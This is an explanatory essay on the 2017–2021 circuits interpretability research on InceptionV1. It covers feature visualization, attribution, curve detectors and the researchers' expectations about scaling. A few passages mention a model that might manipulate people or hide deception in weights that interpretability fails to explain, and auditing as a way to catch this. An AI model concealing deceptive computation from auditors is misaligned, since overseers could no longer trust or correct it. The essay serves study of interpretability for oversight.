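# Did reverse engineering vision networks scale? The expectations of the circuits researchers, 2017 to 2021, and what followed

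## What were the circuits researchers studying, and with what tools?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Between 2017 and 2021, a small group of researchers, first at Google Brain and later at OpenAI, tried to work out what the individual units in one image classifier, InceptionV1, respond to and how the connections between those units produce the responses. They published most of their results in *Distill*, an online journal known for its interactive diagrams. They hoped that the approach would work on much larger systems, that different networks would share parts, and that people could learn about the world by examining a trained model.

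### How a convolutional network computes

An image enters the network as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small window across this grid. At each position it multiplies every number inside the window by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. That last operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. In symbols, the activation of unit *k* at position (*x*, *y*) is

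a_k(x, y) = max(0, b_k + Σ w_k(i, j, c) · h_c(x + i, y + j))

where h_c is channel *c* of the layer below, w_k holds the weights, b_k is the constant, and the sum runs over every offset (*i*, *j*) in the window and every channel *c*. The same weights apply at every position, so each unit yields a whole grid of numbers, which is a channel. When the circuits researchers write of a neuron they usually mean the channel: one detector, running everywhere in the image at once. A positive weight means that activity in the lower neuron pushes the higher one up, and a negative weight means that it pushes the higher one down.

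At several points a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small patch, which halves the width and height of the grid. As the grid shrinks, each number depends on a larger part of the picture. At the end the network averages each channel over its remaining positions, and a last set of weights turns the averages into one score per category, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

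Training adjusts the network's weights little by little to reduce errors on labeled pictures. Because nobody picks the weights by hand, an engineer can print out every number in the network and still not know what a given neuron detects.

### InceptionV1 and ImageNet

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the network under the name GoogLeNet, and it won that year's ImageNet classification contest. Most of its 22 layers with weights sit inside nine "Inception modules". Each module runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions alongside a pooling branch and stacks their outputs. Before the larger convolutions, 1×1 convolutions reduce the number of channels to reduce computation. The network had a twelfth as many parameters as the 2012 winner. Its winning error rate of 6.67 percent (the share of pictures whose true label was missing from the top five guesses) came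 from combining the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each picture. A single network with a single crop, which is closer to what the circuits researchers studied, had an error rate of 10.07 percent.

The training data shaped the features that researchers could find. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 categories, with one label per photograph. Paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk voted on whether each picture showed its category, and a manual check of 1,500 test images found five mistakes. The organizers included 120 dog breeds among the categories to test fine distinctions. Detecting snouts, fur and ears helps a network separate these breeds, and many of InceptionV1's neurons respond to such features. Very few categories name people, although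 people appear in many of the photographs.

The researchers named layers after the modules, so mixed3b is module 3b, and 4e:55 is unit 55 of mixed4e. The grid sizes and channel counts below come from Szegedy and colleagues. The last column mostly follows the opening figure of the group's 2017 article, which Koop reproduces in lecture slides.

| Layer | Grid | Channels | What its neurons mostly respond to |
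|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112×112 | 64 | edges |
| conv2d1, conv2d2 | 56×56 | 64, 192 | edges, short lines, tiny curves |
| mixed3a, mixed3b | 28×28 | 256, 480 | textures and simple shapes |
| mixed4a | 14×14 | 512 | patterns |
| mixed4b, mixed4c | 14×14 | 512, 512 | parts of objects |
| mixed4d, mixed4e | 14×14 | 528, 832 | objects |
| mixed5a, mixed5b | 7×7 | 832, 1,024 | things close to the output categories |

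These channels add up to 5,808. Distill gives the network "around 10,000 unique neurons", presumably because it also counts units inside the modules. Either number is small enough that a few people could consider examining them all.

The researchers chose GoogLeNet only partly for its size. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) wrote in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that they used it because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though they did not yet know why. The group therefore did its deepest work on a network it had chosen partly because it seemed easy to interpret, so success there is weaker evidence about other networks than success on a randomly chosen one would have been.

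### Feature visualization

The group's basic tool was feature visualization, which generates an image of what a neuron responds to. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) started from noise and added only what raised the neuron's activation. They preferred this to the simpler method of collecting the photographs that activate the neuron most, because photographs mix the cause of the activation with whatever tends to accompany it.

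The procedure resembles training with the roles exchanged: the weights stay fixed and the image changes. A researcher first picks a quantity to maximize. For neuron *k* this is its activation over all positions, so the program searches for the image

I* = argmax over I of Σ a_k(x, y; I)

with the sum running over positions. Other targets serve other purposes. Maximizing the squared activations of an entire layer exaggerates whatever that layer already detects in a picture, which is how the well-known DeepDream images came about. Maximizing a category's logit gives a picture of the category. The authors found that this worked better than maximizing the probability, perhaps because the easiest way to make one category probable is often to make its rivals improbable. Having fixed the target, the program starts from random noise, calculates for every pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value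 would increase the target, moves all the pixels a little in the better direction, and repeats.

In this plain form the method fails, because the image fills with fine speckle that activates the neuron strongly but doesn't look like anything recognizable. "Feature Visualization" relates the speckle to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier. It traces part of the speckle to pooling and to convolutions that skip positions, since both leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient (the list of pixel changes that the program follows), but says the cause is not fully understood.

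The search needs some constraint to produce readable pictures, and every constraint has drawbacks. Blurring the image at each step removes the speckle but also removes real edges. A second network trained to generate realistic photographs gives the most lifelike results, but it is hard to tell whether a detail comes from the neuron or the generator. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert relied mainly on a lighter constraint, in which the program shifts, rescales and rotates the image slightly at random before every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up.

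They also changed the coordinates of the search. Their program adjusts the strengths of the waves that add up to the image (its Fourier coefficients) instead of adjusting pixels. It scales those waves so that all frequencies carry equal energy, and it removes the usual correlations between colors. The best possible image stays the same, but the search takes a different path toward it and produces much less speckle. A typical picture took 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rescaling of up to 5 percent and rotations of up to 5 degrees. The researchers judged the improvement by eye and admitted that fair comparisons were difficult. They also could not tell whether the new coordinates only sped up the search or also led it to different images.

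Even a clear picture can mislead, because it shows only one extreme case. The first image for unit 143 of mixed4a had eyes and downward curves, as if the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several images at once, with an added term that rewarded differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes, but they all had a furry texture. Photographs also suggested that the neuron responded to this texture, including one of a spoon with a color and texture much like dog fur. For unit 55 of mixed4e, the same technique produced images of cats, foxes and cars. Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The researchers already took cases like it as a sign that single neurons might not be the right unit of analysis.

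Images generated to represent a category had by then proved useful for checking what a network had learned. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) generated images of dumbbells from an earlier network and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached, probably because the training photographs rarely showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it.

### Attribution, neuron groups and atlases

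A picture of what a neuron detects leaves open whether the detection affects the final answer. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* joined feature visualization to attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network contributed to an output. The authors' version multiplies a neuron's activation by the rate at which the category's logit rises as that activation rises:

attribution of neuron k to category c = a_k · ∂logit_c / ∂a_k

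They could use the formula to show that a floppy-ear detector had fired on a particular photograph and had pushed the answer toward "Labrador retriever". The formula treats the rest of the network as linear, which it is not, and they acknowledged recent work that had found many attribution methods unreliable. They were confident in the formula between adjacent layers, where the relation is close to linear. Later circuits research also focused mostly on adjacent layers.

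One photograph also produces too many activations to study one by one, with tens of thousands in a layer if every channel at every position is counted separately. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" arranged these in a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel. It then applied non-negative matrix factorization, a standard technique that approximates a large table by adding together a few patterns, with no subtraction. Each pattern is a group of neurons that tend to fire together, and a handful of groups can summarize a layer. But each new photograph needs a new set of groups, so the groups did not provide a permanent inventory of the network's parts.

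Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) sought an overall view of InceptionV1 in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and, for each one, recorded the activations of all the neurons in a layer at one random position. They then used UMAP, an algorithm that keeps similar items close together, to lay out the million records on a plane. They divided the plane into cells, averaged the activations within each cell, and made a feature visualization of each average. In the atlas of mixed4c, a region of animal heads gives way to fur, then legs, then the ground under the legs, and then beaches and open water. Comparing layers shows combinations forming. For example, sand and water occupy separate places in mixed4c but merge into a single sandbar-like activation by mixed5b.

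The atlas also led to a testable prediction. Among the activations that separate "great white shark" from "grey whale", the researchers noticed one that looked as much like the red stitching of a baseball as like white teeth in a pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified it as a great white shark. With a larger baseball, the answer became "baseball". They tried ten such patches on 1,000 images each, and the patches changed the answer to the intended one about two times in five. The researchers noted that automatically optimized patches do this far more reliably, but people devised this attack by looking at the inside of the network, which makes it better evidence of understanding than any picture alone.

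The atlas was seriously limited as a tool for taking a network apart, though, because it shows common combinations of neurons but discards the information about how they combine. Atlases of two slightly different networks also cannot be usefully compared, which left open whether networks share their parts.

OpenAI Microscope, a website launched in April 2020 according to InfoQ (2020), was more modest and probably more useful day to day. It showed visualizations of every neuron in the important layers of eight vision networks, along with photographs that strongly activate each one. OpenAI's example was the claim that neuron 4c:447 detects cars using a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237. Anyone could follow links to these neurons and judge the claim for themselves. Looking up a neuron now took seconds instead of minutes, and its permanent address made clear which network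 a claim was about, which had been confusing because five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation.

The remaining step was to read the weights. Many pairs of neurons in neighboring modules have a 1×1 convolution between them that reduces the number of channels, so the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together to get one small grid per pair. This meant ignoring a ReLU in the middle. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made this the basis of a research program, with three claims about features, circuits and universality.

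### People and institutions

The line of work began at Google. Alexander Mordvintsev, Chris Olah (then an intern) and Mike Tyka published *Inceptionism* on June 18, 2015, and two weeks later released their code in *DeepDream*, which also became the name for the hallucinatory pictures people made with it. The group was working at Google Brain, the company's deep learning research team, when it published *Feature Visualization* in November 2017 and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in March 2018. Lucid accompanied the second article, and a 2018 Google Open Source post, also titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, presented it as a free library for making such visualizations.

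Olah first tried to explain neurons by their weights in 2018. Gabriel Goh extended this work, followed by Nick Cammarata, who took on larger circuits and studied curve-detecting neurons in detail. The move from Google to OpenAI was gradual. In March 2019, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, 2019) announced the atlas on Google's blog as a collaboration with colleagues at OpenAI. *Zoom In*, published on March 10, 2020, listed OpenAI as the affiliation of all six of its authors, who called themselves the Clarity team.

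*Zoom In* opened the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in *Distill* with an open discussion channel. The format was looser than an ordinary journal's, with earlier contributors deciding what to admit and an outside editor stepping in only if they disagreed. *Distill* asked readers to treat the contents as early exploratory research. In March 2021 the team also reported on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images together with text, and described neurons that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and writing. Axios, in *Seeing like an AI* (2021), named Goh as the lead researcher.

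On July 2, 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year break that might become permanent. They cited burnout among the journal's volunteers and doubts about whether a journal was the right form (Distill, 2021). They also described complaints that they published too much of their own work there. Olah, who helped draft the announcement, was by then at Anthropic, an AI company that he and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, where he turned to language models.

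## What exactly did they expect, and how sure were they?

Readers have to piece together what the circuits researchers expected, because the team never published one overall forecast. The sources are *Zoom In*, a 2019 forum post in which another researcher described Olah's views, a long interview Olah gave in 2021, and a call for research proposals he contributed to later that year. Some passages report what the team had come to believe from its own work. Others express hopes about work nobody had yet done, or guesses labeled as such.

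### The three claims of *Zoom In*

Olah and colleagues put forward three claims in March 2020 and called them "deliberately speculative":

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in one layer, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand.
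- Similar features and circuits form in different models and tasks. The team called this universality.

They took the format from the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Modern biology still accepts two of them, that the cell is the basic unit of living things and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms. The third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The team thought a strong version of an idea was worth stating even if it might prove wrong, as Schwann's third claim did. They also meant their own claims partly as advice on how to study networks, which can be useful even where the claim behind it is not quite true.

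The circuits researchers were most confident about features. After "thousands of hours" of studying individual neurons, they believed that neurons, "or in some cases, other directions" in the layer, were typically understandable. With that qualification, the claim could hold even if single neurons turned out to be the wrong thing to study. Their examples came from InceptionV1, but they believed that the claims held generally. They knew that many colleagues disagreed. Some argued that networks rely mostly on texture or on patterns too subtle for people to see, and that researchers had misread the neurons that looked meaningful.

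The team acknowledged that polysemantic neurons, which have several meanings, were an exception. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the connection stands for 25 possible relations that nobody can examine separately. The team suspected that networks mix meanings to save space, by spreading a feature over neurons that mainly do something else, and called this superposition. They had no remedy, but hoped researchers might be able to "unfold" a network into a larger one whose neurons each had one meaning, or train networks that did not mix meanings.

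The team had some worked examples of circuits. They had expected the weights to look messy but found orderly patterns, often with symmetries. They also pointed out that such findings can be refuted, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change. But a statement about a few neurons covers very little of what a network does. Explaining a whole network would require breaking statements about its behavior down into statements about circuits. The team wrote that "it seems like" researchers could do this "with sufficient effort", but they had not yet done it, and their longest worked example ran through only four layers.

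The team described its evidence for universality as anecdotal. They suspected that the claim was likely true, but said that circuits research could continue if it was false. Researchers would then have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". The team also wrote that they had "only scratched the surface of understanding a single vision model".

### A network as a very large program

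Four months earlier, on November 1, 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had published a much more ambitious picture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do anything people can do.) Hubinger wrote the post after many exchanges with Olah but warned that it was his own interpretation and not necessarily what Olah believed. Olah commented that the post was a pretty accurate description of his views at the time. He added that he was not speaking for the wider circle around *Distill*, some of whom would disagree with him, especially about safety and strategy.

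The central idea was reverse compilation. A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, and in Hubinger's account, Olah thought that people could do the reverse, turning a trained network back into readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which runs to millions of lines, but it would be faithful to the network and people would be able to understand it. To produce it, people would have to inspect every neuron. Olah reasoned that networks really do learn meaningful features, so enough work would eventually cover all of them. Hubinger noted that many other people in AI safety did not believe such thorough understanding was possible.

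Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked what "faithful" meant. Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team answered after talking to Olah, but did not claim to speak for him. Goh wrote that an exact match was nearly impossible because computers round numbers, but that the readable version should be able to replace the original with no loss of accuracy. Researchers could round weights or remove those that made no difference, but the team was not interested in producing an approximation. This standard is strict, and anyone can check whether an explanation meets it. Dai also asked what the earliest meaningful test would be, and suggested a network of 100 neurons. Goh replied that the team was already working through a fairly sophisticated vision model.

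According to Hubinger, Olah expected networks' concepts to become clearer as the networks improved, up to about human level, and more alien after that. Olah's main hope was that researchers would use the resulting tools to audit models before release. He had less confidence in what the team called microscope AI, in which people learn from a model by inspecting it but never let it act, because he thought such systems probably couldn't compete with ones that act.

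In another comment, Olah listed the properties that skeptics expected would make the approach fail beyond vision, including planning, language, very large size and training by reward. He called the concern pretty reasonable and could imagine the work stalling. But he also thought that nobody in 2013 had expected this much progress on vision models, and that many people had considered understanding them impossible. That history is a reason to discount general pessimism, but not a specific reason to think the same methods would work on language models. Olah also admitted that the beauty of the subject probably motivated him more than optimism did.

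### Olah on scale and language in 2021

In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest language models had hundreds of billions, and even one with 100 billion would be two million times the size of that circuit.

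Olah described several ways to close the gap. The simplest was to continue as before, which he considered more plausible than people might think, though it was not the approach he would have bet on most. Features might become clearer in larger models. Recurring patterns, which the team called motifs, might also let researchers understand many circuits at once. For example, the weights of curve detectors for different orientations are rotated copies of one another, so one explanation covers them all. This had made the curve circuit about 50 times simpler. Even if researchers could simplify a whole model of 100 billion parameters by the same factor, the result would still be 40,000 times the size of the curve circuit.

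He therefore also hoped to find larger structures, comparable to tissues and organs, that would show researchers which parts of a model deserved close study. If a model might be manipulative, they could examine the part that handles social reasoning and skip the part that recognizes fruit. Society might also assign a thousand people to audit important models. Olah considered automation a good fallback but not his favorite option, partly because he liked the idea of people understanding things themselves and partly because automation would combine several immature techniques.

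When 80,000 Hours asked about language models, Olah said he had only recently begun to study them. He and his colleagues had reverse engineered a couple of simple circuits related to a model's ability to learn from its input, and this had seemed "quite easy". He saw no fundamental reason for the approach to fail, though it would have to cover attention heads, which InceptionV1 does not have. He called himself an amateur in the area and thought it reasonable for others to remain skeptical until someone demonstrated success.

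The nearest thing to a probability is in the interview with Olah. Scaling was the problem that scared him most, and he said that being "relatively optimistic" about it perhaps meant "greater than 50% optimistic". He then described himself as "probably slightly delusionally optimistic". He had also become more cautious about polysemantic neurons. *Zoom In* had presented superposition as the apparent cause, but he now called lack of space one theory among several. He said that researchers did not know why neurons mix meanings or whether the mixing would disappear in very large models. He worried that a model might represent something weakly across many neurons, so that anyone looking at one neuron at a time would miss it.

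He thought the work could be valuable even if it did not fully succeed. In the best case, people would understand everything inside a very powerful system and learn from it. If that proved impossible, they might understand one important part well enough to tell whether the model was manipulating them. Failing that, they might catch some problems some of the time, or at least learn how common problems were.

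In October 2021 Olah put the same goals to other researchers. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, offered up to $1 million per project over as much as two years in its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*. In *Interpretability*, the part he wrote, Olah (2021) set an "aspirational goal" of fully reverse engineering any modern network, such as an image classifier or a language model. He suggested several ways to decide whether someone had done so. Researchers could have a theory of every neuron and show, layer by layer, that the weights build each supposed feature from the ones below. They could instead explain every weight. For instance, the weights from InceptionV1's wheel detector to its car detector should be positive only at the bottom of the window, because cars have wheels at the bottom. Or they could write all the weights by hand, without consulting the original,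 and get a network that does the same thing.

Olah thought the curve circuits roughly met all of these standards. No nontrivial network as a whole met any of them. InceptionV1 came closest, with about 30 percent of its neurons reverse engineered. He named scaling as the main weakness of the approach and conceded that the assumption that people can understand every feature was "doing a lot of work" in his argument. Even full success on one network would leave researchers far from a general method for networks of any size.

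The request gives an example of why polysemantic neurons threatened the whole plan. If a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, an auditor will probably suspect bias. But if a neuron that responds to wheels, women and trees excites one that responds to cars, nurses and waterfalls, it is hard to know what to conclude. Olah listed open questions about this problem, including whether networks become less polysemantic as they grow, but did not predict how researchers would solve it.

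### What skeptics said at the time

When *Zoom In* appeared, readers on an online forum for AI safety questioned whether understanding a network's parts would be enough to understand the whole. One compared networks to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. Anyone can predict what a single cell will do next, but there is no obvious shortcut for predicting the grid a million steps later. Others replied that a trained network differs from a random grid because it has learned from a world full of repeated structure, such as trees and cars, and that even the Game of Life has stable patterns that make prediction easier. These replies give a good reason to expect recognizable parts inside a network, but they do not establish that someone who knows the parts can predict the behavior of the whole.

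Another reader worried that researchers would explain 95 percent of a network's weights while the remaining 5 percent contained something dangerous, such as deception. Someone replied that researchers could test for this by rebuilding the explained 95 percent as a separate program and measuring how much worse it performed. A large drop in performance would suggest the explanation had missed something important. Hubinger thought such things were unlikely to be hidden by accident, but the reader who had raised the concern answered that an important computation might simply be hard to untangle.

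One reader, who had not yet read the article, raised a different objection based on residual networks, in which each block of layers adds a small change to its input instead of replacing it. This reader thought the success of very deep residual networks counted against the claims, because it suggested that networks gradually "massage" their data and do not pass through steps that people would recognize. *Zoom In* contained a partial answer, since it reported curve detectors in a residual network with 50 layers. But curve detectors are simple features, and the objection applies most strongly to deeper layers.

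The January 2021 forum post *Transparency and AGI safety* was sympathetic to the program but identified three difficulties. The first was that the work of collecting example images for every neuron grows with the size of both the network and the dataset. Researchers could save effort by studying only the most active groups of closely connected neurons, but they might then overlook the combined effect of many small weights outside those groups.

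The post also pointed out that the method assumes a network has separable parts. InceptionV1 seemed to have them, but other networks might not. The author proposed testing this by deleting parts. For example, one neuron appeared to detect black-and-white images because color detectors inhibited it. If that explanation was complete, removing the color detectors should make the neuron much worse at picking out such images.

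The remaining difficulty was that a neuron's label could be wrong. A researcher may call a neuron a car detector after looking at a limited number of pictures, when it actually responds to something that usually appears with cars. Comparing the neuron's responses with labels that people assign measures how well the two agree, but it still relies on human categories. The author recommended trying the approach on language models and other kinds of network, since one theory might not explain them all.

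Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had not worked on interpretability, replied to Olah's request in *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* (2021). Christiano worried less about scale than Olah did. He argued that the main obstacle was that researchers almost never understood even a small part of a network well. He thought that once they could do that reliably, they could probably automate the steps at a low enough cost for the largest models.

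He was more doubtful that neurons would have simple explanations. Many might be "complicated messes involving unfamiliar concepts" that made sense only alongside other neurons. He suspected that asking what one neuron means in a powerful system might be like asking what one transistor in a computer means. He also doubted that larger models would be easier to read, because their clearest parts might become clearer while the most obscure became more obscure. But he admitted he would have expected existing networks to be more polysemantic than the successful work on circuits suggested.

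Christiano thought the team's most impressive result was an experiment that replaced the network's curve detectors with handwritten ones, which recovered about half of the accuracy lost when the originals were removed. But the sample was small, curves might be among the easiest features, and he wanted a replacement that worked at least as well as the original. He also proposed trying to write a program that people fully understood and that performed as well as the network, which would not require every neuron to have a simple meaning. On this view, researchers could succeed in understanding networks even if they failed to understand single neurons.

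### Six expectations to test

The record supports six expectations that later evidence can confirm or contradict. The researchers held some of them much more firmly than others.

1. Most neurons are understandable. The team believed this after long study of InceptionV1, with the qualification that other directions might sometimes work better. A fair test asks what share of neurons have a description that correctly predicts their responses to new inputs.
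2. Small circuits add up to an account of the model. The team thought this possible with enough effort but had not shown it. Goh's standard provides the test: a readable version should replace the whole network without loss of accuracy.
3. Researchers can resolve polysemanticity. This was a hope. To fulfill it, someone would have to separate the mixed meanings without discarding information that the network uses.
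4. Features and circuits recur across networks. The team suspected so from a few simple visual features. Strong evidence would show the same features, connected by similar weights, in networks that different people trained on different data.
5. More capable models are clearer, up to about human level. Olah based this conjecture on a small number of comparisons, and it calls for measurements across models of very different ability.
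6. The results will be useful for safety and discovery. Olah expected at least some help in catching problems and hoped for much more. The test is whether people find faults that ordinary testing missed, or learn facts about the world that they did not already know.

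## How much of InceptionV1 was reverse engineered, and at what cost?

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides from 2020, Olah estimated that the Clarity team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well". The depth of understanding varied enormously. The team spent months on ten neurons that detect curves and only minutes on many others. The curve detectors are the best evidence that people can reverse engineer part of a trained network, and the time spent on them gives some idea of how much work the remaining neurons would take.

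### What makes a curve detector fire

The ten neurons are in mixed3b, the fifth layer. They respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. The team chose them as a test case because curve detectors are only a small step from edge detectors, whose existence most researchers accept, and because few layers separate them from the pixels. Artificial curves are also easy to draw. The network learned to detect curves even though it was trained only to name the category of each photograph.

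*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) split the statement that a neuron detects curves into four claims. The neuron must fire because of the curve itself, not something that usually accompanies curves. It should respond to curves of many sizes, colors and textures. It should have no important second function. Together, the ten curve detectors should cover every orientation. *Zoom In* (Olah and colleagues) had already listed seven kinds of evidence for such claims: feature visualization, photographs from the dataset, artificial images, rotated photographs, the weights coming into the neuron, the weights going out, and a handwritten copy of the circuit.

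Feature visualization gives the most direct evidence of what causes a neuron to fire. For the curve detectors it always produced curves, even when the team also optimized the images to differ from one another. A neuron with two equally strong triggers would probably have produced two kinds of image. But the method finds only what makes a neuron fire most strongly, so it could miss something that makes it fire weakly.

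The team looked for weaker triggers by examining how one of the ten, 3b:379, responded to ImageNet photographs. It fired in 11 percent of cases. Its average value before the ReLU was about −200, so it was usually far from firing, and activations became exponentially rarer as they grew stronger. The strongest came from photographs with curves like those in its feature visualization. Weaker activations came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines or pictures without arcs, and the most negative values from curves turned more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation.

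Many of the photographs that most strongly activated 3b:379 showed clocks, so someone who looked only at these might have mistaken it for a clock detector. The team therefore used attribution to find what each neuron in the layer below had contributed to 3b:379, and made a feature visualization of the result. The visualizations traced the curves in each photograph.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves with an opposing orientation, and unrelated images. When 3b:379 fired strongly, the image almost always contained a curve. But strong firing was so rare that most of the images labeled as curves activated the neuron weakly or not at all. The team argued that counting images gives too much importance to activations that barely affect later layers, so it weighted each level of activation by its size as well as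 its frequency. Measured this way, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the neuron's average output.

The authors attributed the remaining 45 percent to labeling mistakes and noisy images. They had some grounds for this, because the pictures of contributions revealed faint curves in photographs that Cammarata had labeled as having none. After labeling hundreds of curves, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was there. But the program assembles those pictures from whatever the neurons below detect, and many of those neurons detect small curves, so the pictures are not an independent check. It is safer to say that curves explain at least half of the neuron's output on ordinary photographs, and probably a good deal more.

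Artificial images let the team control what changed. The best drawings of curves raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Color and brightness made little difference, and the neurons tolerated a wide range of radii. They responded partially to straight edges at the right angle, which can be seen as curves with an infinite radius. To check that the neurons weren't responding to any shape with the right orientation, the researchers drew sharp corners and gradually rounded them. The response rose as the corners came closer to arcs. But barely visible changes in a drawing could shift the response by several standard deviations, so the description "detects curves" predicts whether a neuron will fire much better than it predicts how strongly.

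When the team rotated a photograph that excited one curve detector, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the one for the next orientation started. This shows that the detectors respond to rotated versions of the same thing. They left two large gaps and some smaller ones in the circle of orientations. The team thought "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations, helped fill the gaps.

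Four years later, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) reported curve detectors for orientations that had no neuron of their own. Gorton found them by training sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a larger learned list. These detectors are combinations of neurons, so a search through single neurons would not have found them. The description of the ten neurons still held, but it was an incomplete list of the network's curve features, even though the team had studied this family more closely than any other.

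### How the circuit works

The curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in mixed3a. The researchers read these connections by multiplying the weights of the narrow 1×1 layer in between by those of the 5×5 convolution that follows:

W_k(i, j, c) = Σ V_k(i, j, m) · U(m, c)

Here U(m, c) is the weight from channel *c* of mixed3a to channel *m* of the narrow middle layer, and V_k(i, j, m) is the weight from channel *m* to curve detector *k* at offset (*i*, *j*). The sum runs over the middle channels. The result for each pair of neurons is a 5×5 grid that a person can look at.

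Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, call these expanded weights. They preferred to skip the middle layer because it squeezes so much information into so few channels that its neurons often have several meanings. But the calculation ignores the ReLU, which can make its predictions wrong. Suppose a middle channel has a weight of 2 from neuron A and −3 from neuron B, and passes its output on with a weight of 1. The expanded weights are then 2 and −3. If only A fires, with an activation of 1, they correctly predict a contribution of 2. If only B fires, also with an activation of 1, they predict −3, but the ReLU replaces the negative value with zero, so B contributes nothing. Expanded weights are therefore a good guide to which neurons a connection involves, but they can give the wrong size for an effect or indicate one that doesn't occur.

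The grid of weights between an early and a late curve detector with the same orientation contains a curve of positive weights surrounded by zeros and small negative numbers. The late neuron responds to small pieces of curve at every point along a larger curve. When the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative.

The following example uses invented numbers, a 3×3 window and only two early detectors, one for small arches and one for small cups (upside-down arches). The late neuron is meant to detect a large arch, and its constant is −4.

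```
weights from the         weights from the
arch detector            cup detector

 -1    3   -1              0   -3    0
  3   -1    3             -3    0   -3
 -1   -1   -1              0    0    0
```

A large arch in the window makes the early arch detector fire with an activation of 1 at the top center and 0.8 at the middle left and middle right. A large cup makes the early cup detector fire at 0.8 on both sides and 1 at the bottom center. A straight line along the top row slightly resembles both shapes, so both detectors fire at 0.3 at all three positions in the row.

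| Image in the window | Calculation | Output after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Large arch | 3(1) + 3(0.8) + 3(0.8) − 4 = 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Large cup | −3(0.8) − 3(0.8) + 0(1) − 4 = −8.8 | 0 |
| Straight line | (−0.3 + 0.9 − 0.3) − 0.9 − 4 = −4.6 | 0 |
| Large arch, one row lower | −1(1) − 1(0.8) − 1(0.8) − 4 = −6.6 | 0 |

The last row shows why position matters. When the arch moves down one row, its pieces fall on negative weights and the neuron does not fire. But the copy of the neuron one row lower fires, so the channel as a whole marks where the arch is.

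The real weights have more structure than this. When an early and a late detector have slightly different orientations, the positive weights are stronger on the side of the curve where the two agree better. The early detectors in mixed3a also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, which "Curve Detectors" calls echoes. The detectors in mixed3b have no echoes, plausibly because opposing curves inhibit them.

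The outgoing weights fit the same account. Neurons that receive strong input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and they use the curve detectors as one would expect. Neurons one layer further on are harder to label. Neuron 4a:406 appeared to be an upward-facing curve detector with puzzling extra responses, until photographs showed that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The researchers cited it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be.

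### The handwritten version

The handwritten circuit is the hardest of the seven tests to pass by accident, because a network built from a misreading of the weights would probably fail to detect curves. According to the 2020 slides, the team wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, from the pixels up to the curve detectors, without copying the trained values. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the artificial neurons with the originals on drawn curves and found that they "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and orientations.

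Drawings test only what the researchers already believed the neurons did. A more demanding test is to replace InceptionV1's own neurons with the artificial ones and measure the network's accuracy. As Christiano noted, the artificial neurons recovered only about half of the accuracy lost by removing the originals. The handwritten algorithm was therefore correct but incomplete, because it left out something that the original neurons provided to later layers.

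Some of the missing half may lie in the small weights. "Zoom In" acknowledges that each curve detector has many small incoming weights whose purpose the team did not understand. "Visualizing Weights" raises the same problem for the whole network. The researchers normally examined only a neuron's largest weights, because going through the long tail of small ones was impractical. They did not know how much the small weights mattered, but suspected that neurons with several meanings might make these weights important.

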